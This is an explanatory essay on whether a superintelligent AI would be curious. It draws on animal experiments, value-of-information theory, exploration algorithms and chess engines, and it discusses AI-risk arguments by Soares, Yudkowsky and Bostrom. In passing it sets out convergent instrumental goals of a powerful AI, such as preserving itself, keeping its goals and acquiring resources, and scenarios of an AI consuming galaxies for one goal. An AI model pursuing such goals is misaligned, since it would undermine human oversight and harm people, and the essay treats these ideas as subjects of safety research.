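# Would a superintelligence be curious? Drives, emotions and the usefulness of knowledge

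## What is curiosity, and why ask whether a superintelligence would have it?

Curiosity is the motive that leads humans and many other animals to investigate what they do not understand, often when the answer will bring them no food or safety. Psychologists have written about it since the nineteenth century, and computer scientists have spent more than three decades building versions of it into learning machines. It has also become a topic in debates about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Would such a system be curious, or would it gather information only as a means to something else?

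The question matters because many people find a "yes" reassuring. They reason roughly that nothing becomes very intelligent without learning a great deal, and nothing learns a great deal without curiosity, so a superintelligence will be curious. And because there is so much to learn about humans, it will want to keep them around. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he regularly hears the first half of this argument from economists, longevity researchers and technologists, who often go on to the second half. He rejects both halves in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* (2023). *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, groups the argument with others that infer from a machine's intelligence that it will share some human emotion or value,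 such as empathy or a sense of beauty, and will therefore treat people well. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think curiosity is "convergent", which would mean that agents with very different goals would all tend to have it.

### Three things under one word

Soares thinks people run together three things when they talk about curiosity:

- curiosity as something people enjoy and care about for its own sake, as part of a good life;
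- curiosity as an evolved drive, which spread because it made animals behave in useful ways;
- curiosity as the behaviour itself: noticing a surprise, attending to it, and staying with it until an explanation turns up.

The behaviour can occur without the enjoyment or the drive. Someone buying an old house might lift the carpets, ask why one wall sounds hollow, pay a surveyor to put a camera down the drains, and keep investigating a damp patch until she knows where the water comes from. She behaves just as a curious person would, but she does it because a mistake would cost her money. She doesn't enjoy investigating, and if the seller gave her a reliable guarantee to pay for all repairs, she would stop.

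She is human and has the drive, even if it is not active here. Soares's claim is about minds that might lack it altogether, and he argues by analogy with survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if a truck crushes it (the coffee example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell). The robot can work this out and reject any plan that involves walking in front of trucks, without fearing death. In the same way, a machine can work out that an unexplained anomaly might matter to its plans and investigate it, even if it lacks the drive.

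Soares presents this as a modest argument. He says that the step from "the AI will need to do what curious people do" to "the AI will value knowledge for its own sake" is invalid. He also suspects that the conclusion is false, though his argument doesn't show that, and he allows that an AI might develop something vaguely like a human drive. One reader who replied to his post accepted that a superintelligence could plan its way into curious behaviour, but asked how a machine would become that clever in the first place. The reader argued that a curiosity drive is a very effective way for a system to improve itself while it is still learning, so powerful AIs will have one by default. The two views are compatible, because Soares is discussing what a finished mind needs and the reader is discussing how minds get made.

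Some of the disagreement is only about what the word "curiosity" means. *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* (2025) defines it broadly, as a drive to gain information, while noting that some theorists reserve the term for cases with no practical incentive. A loose enough version of the broad definition would cover the house buyer and nearly any capable machine. But we couldn't infer from that kind of curiosity what the machine would care about once it had the information it needed.

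### Goals, drives and feelings

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with another goal. A house buyer's interest in drains is instrumental. An astronomer who would keep studying galaxies without a salary or readers has knowledge of galaxies as a terminal goal. The two kinds of goal can look alike from outside for years, until the knowledge stops being useful and only an agent that wants it for its own sake keeps pursuing it.

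A drive is a standing push towards some kind of behaviour that works without the agent having to reason out what the behaviour is good for. Hunger, for example, makes people eat without their having to think about cell metabolism. A curiosity drive is a built-in or learned motive that makes finding things out rewarding in itself. The reason a motive exists may not be part of the motive, which causes a lot of confusion about whether curiosity is instrumental. Curiosity evolved because knowledge helped animals survive and breed, but an animal looking into a box just wants to see what is inside.

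Emotions are more complicated than drives, because a human emotion usually combines a push to act with a feeling and with attitudes about that feeling. Yudkowsky and Soares divide human curiosity into the impulse to investigate, the enjoyment of following that impulse, and the judgment that the enjoyment is worthwhile. They also include the fondness people feel when they see a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the trash and recognise the impulse. They argue that each of these depends on its own machinery in the brain, and that a mind could have the impulse without the rest.

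Fascination is sustained interest in one object for its own sake, such as that of someone who studies beetles for forty years. A curiosity drive need not produce it, since ordinary curiosity tends to fade once a question is answered. Anyone who hopes that a superintelligence will preserve humanity out of interest is hoping for fascination with humans, which is much more specific than a general desire to learn.

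A state can also be felt without steering behaviour, or steer behaviour without being felt. Many moods are vivid but change nothing the person does, while a reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove before any pain arrives. Soares argues that an AI might likewise contain some process analogous to an emotion without that process being connected to its choices the way emotions are in people. How a superintelligence would treat the world depends on what steers its behaviour. A machine that sought out novelty and felt nothing would do the same things as one that felt wonder, though the difference would matter a great deal to the machine's own welfare. The term "curiosity drive" therefore leaves open whether any feeling is involved.

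### Curiosity in humans and other animals

In the early twentieth century, theories of motivation tried to explain behaviour by physical gratification and the avoidance of physical harm, but curiosity did not fit them well. *Natural curiosity*, by the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023), describes some observations that were hard to explain this way. Rats that had gone 24 hours without food were returned to a cage with fresh bedding, and they explored the bedding before they touched the food in plain view. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty crossed a painfully electrified floor to reach new territory. Rhesus monkeys kept working at a mechanical puzzle of six catches, clasps and levers until they could open it reliably, though they could see from the start that it contained no food.

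The psychologist Daniel Berlyne concluded that curiosity is a motive in its own right, because animals start exploring too early in life to have learned that it leads to food, and they continue when it is dangerous. On his account, as Marvin and Shohamy (2016) summarise it, curiosity arises when uncertainty or a lack of information makes an animal uncomfortable, which makes it a drive like hunger. In *The psychology of curiosity*, the economist George Loewenstein (1994) treats curiosity more specifically as a kind of deprivation that comes from perceiving a gap between what one knows and what one wants to know. He wanted to explain curiosity's odder features, such as its intensity, how quickly it passes, and how often the answer disappoints.

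A gap theory suggests that people will be most curious where they already know something, and they generally are. Nagel cites experiments in which people cared most about the answers to trivia questions when they were about half sure of them, and in which infants looked away from events that were too predictable or too chaotic. Monkeys will even act to produce moderate uncertainty. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen game with no reward, in which two buttons made puppets appear with different amounts of randomness in their position. When the animals could perceive the difference, they shifted towards choosing the moderately random button.

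None of this quite isolates the drive, because what an animal learns by exploring might always be useful later. The better experiments apply the house buyer's test by making the information useless and seeing whether the animal still wants it. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, trained two rhesus macaques to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds later the monkey got either a big or a small drink of water, with equal odds whichever target it had chosen. One colour brought up a symbol whose shape showed the size of the coming drink, while the other brought up a symbol at random. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other close to 100%.

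The experimenters ran a second version to test whether the monkeys were just getting their mouths ready to enjoy the water more. This time an informative symbol always appeared well before the water, and the monkeys' choice determined only whether they learned the result immediately or after a delay. Both monkeys chose to know immediately. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices too. The brain cells that responded to the prospect of water also responded to the prospect of information.

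Those monkeys gave up nothing for the information. *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* (Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin, 2015) describes a later experiment in which monkeys did give up water to learn early how a gamble had turned out, about 25% of the drink according to the University of Rochester. In *Representations of the intrinsic value of information in mouse orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), Bussell, Badman and colleagues offered 36 thirsty mice two ports, each with a one-in-four chance of water after a ten-second wait. Smells at one port revealed the outcome in advance, while smells at the other revealed nothing. The mice chose the informative port 78% of the time. The researchers then reduced the water at that port for six of the mice and found that the information was worth about 4 to 6 microlitres of water to them. Bussell told Thau (2026),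 in *Wouldn’t you like to know?*, that the team had struggled for a long time to find a version of the task that worked.

People will put up with pain to satisfy their curiosity. In an experiment by Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan that Nagel describes, participants who thought they were waiting for a study to begin sat for four minutes with a box of trick pens. Pens with red stickers always gave a shock when clicked, green ones never did, and yellow ones might or might not. On average, they clicked 4.2 yellow pens, 1.7 green and 1.0 red.

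The animals may want knowledge for its own sake, but the experiments allow other explanations. The mice cared less about the information when the wait was shorter, which would make sense if they disliked suspense or enjoyed looking forward to a drink they knew was coming. The Zuckerman Institute's *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice* lists both possibilities alongside a hardwired taste for information. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka raise another possibility, that a symbol promising a big drink might please a monkey more than a symbol promising a small one disappoints it. Under all these explanations, the animal still seeks information it can't use, so calculating usefulness can't be its whole motive.

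Not every clever animal behaves this way. In *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations*, capuchins put objects on a machine that only certain objects would activate, as long as doing so could earn them food. They stopped when there was no immediate food to earn, and so missed information they could have used, even where a test would have shown them which object to choose on the next trial. These monkeys seem to have had neither a drive to investigate nor enough foresight to manage without one. Such a drive can make up for poor foresight, and much of the dispute about superintelligence is over how much foresight a mind needs before it can do without the drive.

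### What curiosity is after

Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about whether curiosity is directed at knowledge or at information. In the standard mathematical sense, a signal carries more information the less predictable it is, so a television screen full of static carries a huge amount. In an example from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which Nagel takes up, a curious agent would never look away from the static if curiosity were an appetite for raw information. But static is boring because it contains no pattern to learn, and a dark room is also boring, since its pattern takes no time to learn.

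Nagel concludes that curiosity aims at gaining knowledge, and that one can know only what is true. Peter Carruthers, another philosopher, argues that this can't describe bees, because a creature needs some concept of a thing to want it, and bees have no concept of knowledge. On his view, a lost bee's curiosity has a question as its content (where is the hive?), and it sets off the kind of flying that tends to answer the question. In places he says that belief satisfies curiosity. Nagel objects that a false belief would then end the search as well as a true one, which makes it hard to see how curiosity would have helped animals. She proposes that curious animals have an appetite for surprise. A bee can be surprised without having any concept of knowledge, and creatures that learn by correcting their predictions gain knowledge when something surprises them.

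The word "curious" can describe machines that seek different things, and the difference would affect how they behave. A system that sought unpredictable input might keep watching a screen of static, while one that sought only to settle its questions might accept the first answer it found.

### The positions in dispute

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a superintelligence can get all the practical benefits of curiosity by estimating the value of information, which is how much learning something before choosing would improve its expected result. Schmidhuber and other researchers who think curiosity is central to intelligence hold instead that a learner with limited time and computing power needs a curiosity drive. Nagel (2023) makes a similar argument about short-lived animals in *Knowledge and surprise*. Training could also leave a curiosity drive in a system that doesn't need one, as Yudkowsky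 and Soares acknowledge. Elon Musk has proposed making AI as curious as possible, on the theory that a curious machine would find humanity too interesting to destroy.

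## Can an agent seek knowledge only because it is useful?

An agent could, in principle, seek knowledge only because it is useful. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard way to calculate what a piece of knowledge is worth to an agent. The agent could investigate whenever that value exceeded the value of the time and resources the investigation would use. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely work this way. But the calculation is difficult because an agent often can't tell in advance what it might find, let alone what the finding would be good for.

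### The value of information

Suppose an agent may pull one of two levers, once. The safe lever gives a reward of 0.6. The unknown lever gives either 1 or 0, with equal odds, so it gives 0.5 on average and the agent should pull the safe one. Now suppose someone offers to reveal what the unknown lever gives before the agent chooses. The agent will then pull the unknown lever if it gives 1 and the safe lever otherwise, so it will get 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, or 0.8 on average. That is 0.2 more than the safe lever alone gives, so the answer is worth 0.2, and the agent should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 to learn it.

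The value of information is the expected result of the best choice after learning, minus the expected result of the best choice now:

$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid s]\Big] - \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

*a* stands for the available actions, *U(a)* for how good an action's result is by the agent's own goals (its utility), and *s* for the things the agent might learn. The agent doesn't need to know which answer it will get, because it averages over all of them, weighted by their probabilities. Learning the answer is valuable only because it might change the agent's choice. If the unknown lever gave either 0.5 or 0, finding out which would have no value, since the agent would pull the safe lever in both cases.

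In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of a Bayesian agent. Such an agent holds its beliefs as probabilities, revises them by Bayes' rule when it learns something, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse would rather use a probability based on everything he knows than one that ignores half of it, if each is correct for the evidence behind it. Others had reached similar results earlier. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and a proof in a 1954 book by L. J. Savage.

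The proof starts with the action that looks best now. That action is still available after any possible observation, so the best action in light of the observation must look at least as good. Averaged over all possible observations, the value of the original action equals its value now, because an agent's current expectation is the average of the expectations it might have after observing. The average value of the best action after looking is therefore at least as high, and it is strictly higher if some possible observation would make the agent prefer a different action.

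Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to setting taxes. A government that can choose a separate tax regime for each state will do at least as well, measured by total income, as one that must choose a single regime for the whole country, because it can pick the same regime everywhere if that turns out to be best.

Paul Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989), extended Good's argument to evidence that leaves the agent uncertain, such as a glimpse of a coloured cloth in poor light, which shifts the probabilities without settling the question. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, showed that the argument needs even less structure. Roughly, an agent must expect its beliefs to change in a way it now regards as learning, so that its present probabilities equal its expected future ones. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026)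 describes the result as a Bayesian agent trusting a better-informed version of itself. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) uses the value of information to decide what an AI agent should retrieve.

### When information does harm

Good's theorem covers only free information, and most information takes time, money or effort to get. Even free information can leave an agent worse off.

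Sometimes examining a thing changes it. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment, but uses it up by lighting it to check that it's dry. Other people may also react to what the agent knows. Two farmers who would gladly insure each other against a flood can't do so once both have learned which valley will flood. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that such responses can leave people worse off.

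An agent also has to expect to use the information sensibly. In an example from Skyrms, a prisoner should not run an experiment because he is convinced that his captor will put a worm in his brain that makes him believe the opposite of what the experiment shows.

Other exceptions depend on disputed theories of rational choice, such as evidential decision theory, on which an agent judges an action partly by what choosing it would be evidence for. In Newcomb's problem, a player may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A tester who predicts people's choices fairly well has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A follower of this theory would refuse a free peek into the closed box. He reasons that after peeking he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and that taking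 both would be evidence that the closed box is empty.

Attitudes to risk can have a similar effect. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but they also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Having both preferences violates expected-utility theory, though some philosophers think it is reasonable. Ahmed and Salow show that in at least one of the two choices, a person with both preferences has a reason to turn down free information about the draw, because the information would make her willing to take the option she now rejects.

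Their other example needs no unusual attitude to risk. An observer glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand points to one of 60 positions. She can see where it points only to within one position on either side, so if it points to 53, she can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so she will think the hand probably points to an even number. If it points to 52, she will think the number is probably odd. If bets on "odd" and "even" cost 60 cents each and pay a dollar, she should buy neither before looking. After looking she will buy one, and it will always lose. The example works only if she can't tell exactly what her evidence is, since otherwise she could work out that the hand must point to the middle of the three positions. Some philosophers deny that evidence can be unclear in this way.

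The last exceptions are agents that use a range of probabilities instead of a single number and judge each action by its worst case. For these agents, *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that free information can have negative value if they must act on the signal they receive, but not if they may ignore it.

A superintelligence might run into some of these exceptions, particularly when it deals with other agents that can see what it knows. But they are all reasons for an agent to want less information than Good's theorem implies it should, not reasons to want information it could never use, as a curious animal does.

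### Paying to find out

Usually, the agent can find out what the unknown lever pays only by pulling it. This creates a trade-off between exploration (trying options to learn about them) and exploitation (using the best option known so far).

Now the agent has N pulls to divide between the same two levers. The unknown lever gives a reward of 1 every time or 0 every time. If the agent uses only the safe lever, it earns 0.6N. If it tries the unknown lever first, that pull earns 0.5 on average and shows which reward the lever gives. On each of the other N − 1 pulls, the agent earns 1 if the unknown lever was good, or returns to the safe lever and earns 0.6 if it wasn't, which averages 0.8. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.8(N − 1), or 0.8N − 0.3.

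With only one pull, exploring is a mistake, since it earns 0.5 on average instead of 0.6. With two pulls, exploring earns 1.3 on average instead of 1.2, and with ten it earns 7.7 instead of 6.0. On average, the agent loses 0.1 on the first pull and gains 0.2 on each later one. It should explore immediately, because a later discovery leaves fewer pulls on which to use it. Someone who saw the agent leave a lever with a reliable reward for one it knew nothing about might well call it curious, but the agent gets no reward for the knowledge itself.

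The agent's willingness to explore depends on how promising the unknown option looks and how many choices it has left. If the chance that the unknown lever is good falls from one in two to one in ten, the first pull gives up 0.5 on average and each later pull gains only 0.04, so exploring is worthwhile only if the agent has at least 14 pulls. If the chance is one in a hundred, it needs at least 149. A superintelligence that expected to last for billions of years would therefore have reason to test some very unpromising ideas, as long as the tests used few resources.

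The agent in this example has the right probabilities and calculates the best choice from them. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) tests whether a machine can also learn to explore just by learning what earns reward. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to play a game with three levers, each of which paid out with a fixed but hidden probability. They gave it no bonus for novelty. The levers stayed the same for a random number of rounds, 30 on average, before the researchers replaced them. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the play of someone who already knows the best lever, the model scored 0.70. Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a random estimate of each lever's payoff based on the results so far and pulls the lever with the highest estimate, scored 0.61.

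The model succeeded only when it had both a use for the knowledge and a way to keep it. When the levers changed every round on average, its score fell to 0.04, about the level of random play. It also fell to that level when Rentschler and Roberts cut the model's memory from the last 1,024 symbols of its history to the last 32. They found the same pattern in a game where the model had to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes.

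The experiment doesn't show that the model was calculating the value of information. In the lever game it did about as well when training gave no weight to future rounds, so it can't have been exploring for the sake of later rewards. Rentschler and Roberts suspect that its estimates of the levers' payoffs vary almost at random while it has little experience, which makes it try different levers by accident. On the frozen lake, though, giving weight to the future raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67. The training data came from random play, so the model didn't have to discover for itself that trying things is useful. Still, its exploration came from training on the task reward alone.

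### Knowledge as a means to almost any goal

The agent with the levers wanted reward, but it would have had the same reason to explore if the levers had produced medicine or paperclips. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalises this point. He argues that some instrumental goals are convergent, because achieving them would help agents with a wide range of terminal goals in a wide range of situations. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, gaining resources and improving one's own thinking. He adds that agents will tend to value many kinds of information because information, like better thinking, leads to better decisions. An AI that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would have a reason to study physics, because physics would help it build faster computers.

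Bostrom doesn't think this makes curiosity itself convergent. He lists scientific curiosity among the values that people associate with wisdom, and says we shouldn't assume a superintelligence will share them. He also dislikes the word "drive" for convergent goals, because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. He points out that we wouldn't say most adults in modern societies have a drive to file a tax return, even though they have good reasons to file one.

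Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent would be indifferent to knowledge or prefer less of it. With reliable expert advice, it may have little need to understand a subject itself. Learning takes time and effort, and storing and processing knowledge takes resources. The agent might have a terminal goal of staying ignorant about something, as people do when they avoid hearing how a film ends. It might also bargain better if others know that it lacks certain information. His example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

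At the other extreme, Bostrom thinks an agent would value improving its own mind very highly if its goals were fairly unbounded and it had a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, with the power to shape the future. We should therefore expect a superintelligence with large ambitions to do a lot of research, at least while it is gaining power.

### Knowledge whose use nobody can foresee

The strongest objection to this account is that much useful knowledge doesn't look useful until someone has it. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this objection themselves in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. In their example, someone notices a slightly odd patch of dirt. She has no reason to think it matters, but she digs out of curiosity and finds buried treasure. An agent that investigated only when it could see a benefit would have missed it.

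Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people find the example persuasive because they already have a sense of which things are worth investigating. A strange squawking from the bathroom makes people very curious, and a discoloured patch of ground makes them slightly curious, but nobody wakes up curious about why their hand is still attached to their wrist. These reactions evolved because, over a very long time, they tended to be useful. A machine could study the same history, form the concept of information that turns out to be valuable for non-obvious reasons, and estimate how often each kind of inquiry produces it. It might then investigate all mysterious squawking, dig up odd patches of ground when digging takes little effort, and adjust the policy as results come in. It could therefore estimate the value of digging without having treasure, or anything else in particular, in mind.

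They also think that such a machine would soon do better than human instinct. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that an angry Thor caused lightning. Students today often find the real explanation boring, although it is much more useful. Human curiosity evolved long before physics existed and hasn't had time to adjust.

This answer works well for patches of dirt, because the agent can learn from many similar cases. In a wholly new domain, it has no record of which questions tend to have useful answers, but it could base its estimates on a broader category. Before anyone knew what the first telescopes would show, for example, someone might have reasoned that new instruments often reveal useful things. Broader categories give rougher estimates, though, and at some point the agent is relying on starting assumptions from its training or its designers rather than on experience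 of similar cases.

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) made part of this problem precise in *MDPs with Unawareness*. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of an agent that moves between situations by choosing actions. In their version, the agent is unaware of some of the actions it could take, as a beginner at a video game might not realise that the game responds to eye movements. But it knows that it may be missing something, and it can take an "explore" action that sometimes reveals a new option. The model also includes discovery probabilities, which are the chances of finding something on the first attempt, the second and so on, given that there is something to find. These chances might rise with each failure, as when someone looking for the power button on a phone runs out of places to look. They might also fall, as when a mathematician looking for a proof begins to doubt that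 there is one.

Whether the agent can learn to act nearly as well as possible depends on whether its chances of discovery on successive attempts have a finite sum. Suppose one hidden action is better than any the agent knows, and the chances of finding it on successive attempts are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. These add up to less than 1, and the chance that the agent hasn't found the action stays above one half however long it searches. If the chances were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum would grow without limit, and the probability of finding the action would approach 1 as the agent kept searching. Halpern and colleagues prove that the finite and infinite cases differ in this way in general. If the sum is finite, no algorithm can guarantee nearly optimal results, even if the agent knows that the better action exists and how much reward it brings. If the sum is infinite, an algorithm can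 learn to act nearly optimally, though it may take exponentially long when the sum grows very slowly. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) applies the model to robots, which may not know most of the useful movements their bodies can make.

The impossibility result covers every algorithm, including one that finds exploring rewarding in itself. A curious agent might search for longer, but it would still have no guarantee of success in the bad cases. The algorithm that succeeds in the good cases, however, needs the discovery probabilities as an input. It stops searching a situation once those probabilities imply that it has very likely found anything there is to find. If the probabilities are wrong, it may stop too soon, and Halpern and colleagues leave open how an agent in unfamiliar territory should arrive at them.

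London and Mohseni offer a partial answer for an agent that doesn't know what distinctions it is missing. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and at first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection they realise that they could divide it in several ways. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one division gives each of them what they want. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, stopping to refine one's options in this way has positive expected value. Their reasoning resembles Good's. An option might turn out to have a better version and a worse one. The agent could then choose the better one, whereas its present estimate of the option's value is an average of the two. The agent doesn't have to know what it will discover, but it needs some probabilities for how much the versions might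 differ in value, and the refining has to take little effort.

So an agent needs some initial assumptions about how useful unfamiliar things tend to be. If it is certain that the unknown lever is worthless, it will never pull it and never find out that it was wrong. A curiosity drive would protect against that mistake, because a curious agent explores even when it expects no benefit. But a drive also contains assumptions, because evolution or training set its strength and targets in old environments. In a wholly new one, it could push the agent towards the wrong questions, as human curiosity did with lightning. An agent that estimates usefulness can at least change its policy once it sees results.

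Open-minded starting assumptions can lead an agent to explore much as a drive would. An algorithm called R-MAX, which Halpern and colleagues build on, acts as if any action it hasn't tried often enough would earn the highest possible reward. This makes it explore thoroughly, and once it has learned what an action does, it stops favoring that action for being new. The algorithm still pursues only reward, and explores because it treats the unknown as a likely source of it, though someone could call that built-in optimism a kind of curiosity.

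I therefore think the unforeseeable-knowledge objection shows only that an agent seeking knowledge for its usefulness needs to treat the unknown as possibly valuable.

Calculating exactly how useful a piece of knowledge will be usually takes far more computation than a real machine can do, and some researchers think a drive to seek knowledge is the best shortcut.

### What such an agent would leave alone

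An agent that seeks knowledge only because it is useful ignores anything that can't affect its choices. Unlike the monkeys that gave up part of their water to learn early how a gamble had turned out, it would give up nothing for the news, because it would have nothing left to decide. If it were sure that the history of the Byzantine court or the mating calls of extinct frogs would never bear on its plans, it would make no effort to learn about them. It might study them for a while in case they proved useful, but it would lose interest as that became less likely.

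It would also stop exploring once it no longer expected the gains to be worth the resources. In the lever example this happens after a single pull, however many pulls remain. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a much larger case, in which a superintelligence with a billion galaxies wants to eat tasty cheesecake and can't calculate the best recipe in advance. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind of cheesecake, never the same one twice, along with any technology that might help. Once further improvements were negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat only that kind until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this unbearably dull, and it wouldn't care. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a real AI to want cheesecake, but they think the example shows that an agent can explore very thoroughly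 without valuing variety.

Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), with the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Early on, it would devote many resources to finding better ways to make paperclips and to harvest material from stars. As the search yielded less, it would spend less time thinking and more time making paperclips, always by the best method it knew. He argues that evolution gave humans boredom to make them explore, but that people now want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. He ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the human qualities whose loss would destroy most of the value of the future.

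One reader of the essay doubted that this kind of boredom is typical even of humans, since many people happily keep winning the same way for years. A more general objection is that any efficient searcher will behave as if bored while most possibilities remain untested, because retesting old ones wastes effort. That is true, and for a complicated goal this stage might last a very long time. It could also start again whenever the world changed, just as new levers give an agent a reason to experiment. But the agent would be looking only for better ways to reach its goal. The cheesecake eater would test a vast number of recipes without wanting to know what a human thought of them, unless the answer might improve the cheesecake.

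## How do chess engines win without emotions, and does the comparison carry over?

Chess engines, unlike the cheesecake eater, are real, and they search an enormous number of possibilities in pursuit of one goal. Yudkowsky and Soares use them as an example of skill without emotion. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that Stockfish is neither happy nor sad, and that it beats the best humans without the prospect of feeling exhilarated after a hard-won victory. How much this shows about curiosity depends on how an engine decides which moves to examine, and some of the best engines use a rule that looks rather like curiosity.

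### How Stockfish chooses a move

Stockfish, a chess engine, looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and replies. It scores the position at the end of each sequence, then works backwards, assuming each side will pick its best move. Suppose a capture wins a pawn, but one of the opponent's thirty possible replies wins a rook. Stockfish scores the capture by that reply, since a good opponent would choose it.

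Following every line would take far too long, so the program skips most of them. Its safest method is alpha-beta pruning. Suppose Stockfish has found a move worth +0.4. It starts on a second move and finds that the first reply it checks would leave it at −1. It can drop the second move immediately, because the opponent will have that reply available whatever the other 29 replies lead to. In decision theory terms, examining those 29 has no value, since no result could change Stockfish's choice.

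The program also takes shortcuts that can go wrong. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version used rules of thumb to identify promising lines and searched them more deeply than others. In most positions it also assumed that moving was better than passing.

For years Stockfish scored positions with a handwritten formula that added up points for pieces, pawn structure, king safety and so on. Stockfish 12 introduced a neural network that learns to score positions from examples, and Stockfish 16.1 dropped the handwritten formula altogether in 2024. According to the release notes for Stockfish 18 (2026), the program can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware and is stronger than any human even on old machines.

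### How AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero choose what to examine

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for the Stockfish of the time. Silver and colleagues gave it no knowledge of chess beyond the rules, and it learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. In a 100-game match against Stockfish at a minute a move, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), a volunteer project, uses the same method.

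For any position, the neural network in these engines estimates how the game will probably end and how likely each legal move is to be the right one. According to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, the engine uses these estimates to search a tree of possible moves. It starts from the position on the board and follows one move after another until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the engine uses the result to update the average score of every move on the path. It repeats this many times (800 for each move in AlphaZero's training games) and then plays the move it has visited most.

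At each step down the tree, the engine follows whichever move has the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

*Q* is the average result of the lines the engine has examined after that move. *P* is the network's initial estimate of how likely the move is to be right, *N* is the number of times the engine has visited the move, and *N*<sub>total</sub> is the total number of visits to all the moves available in that position. The constant *c* sets how strongly the engine favours moves it has examined less.

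Suppose *c* is 1.5 and the engine has made 100 visits, divided between two moves. Move A has an average result of 0.55, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, a first guess of 0.6, and 80 visits. Move B has an average of 0.50, a first guess of 0.4, and 20 visits. The square root of 100 is 10, so the scores are

$$A:\; 0.55 + \frac{1.5 \times 0.6 \times 10}{81} \approx 0.66 \qquad B:\; 0.50 + \frac{1.5 \times 0.4 \times 10}{21} \approx 0.79$$

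The engine examines B next, although B looks worse on both estimates. This is sensible because B's average comes from only 20 visits and could easily be wrong. If another visit revealed a strong continuation, B's average would rise and the engine would return to B more often.

If the averages never changed, the engine would visit B 18 times in a row before it went back to A. B would get about 1,000 of the first 10,000 visits and about 12,000 of the first million, or just over 1%. In AlphaZero *c* isn't quite constant. *Chess AI* (2021) notes that it increases as the search goes on, though the increase is slow. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives settings for the same rule that raise *c* from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 visits.

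### Is the bonus a small version of curiosity?

The second part of the formula is an "exploration bonus encouraging less-visited moves", as the code of lczerolens, a software library for studying Lc0, describes it. The bonus is somewhat like a drive, because the engine never calculates what another visit to B would be worth. B's bonus of about 0.29 depends only on the network's first guess and the visit counts, so it would be just as large if A were already a certain win.

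But the bonus affects only which moves the engine explores. After each visit, the engine updates its averages with an estimate of how the game will end, which includes nothing for novelty. The network trains on the results of finished games and on the moves the search visited most. If the engine counted novelty as part of a good result, it would sometimes steer a real game into a strange position even though that lowered its chance of winning. Engineers build novelty rewards into other learning machines, but AlphaZero and Lc0 don't have them.

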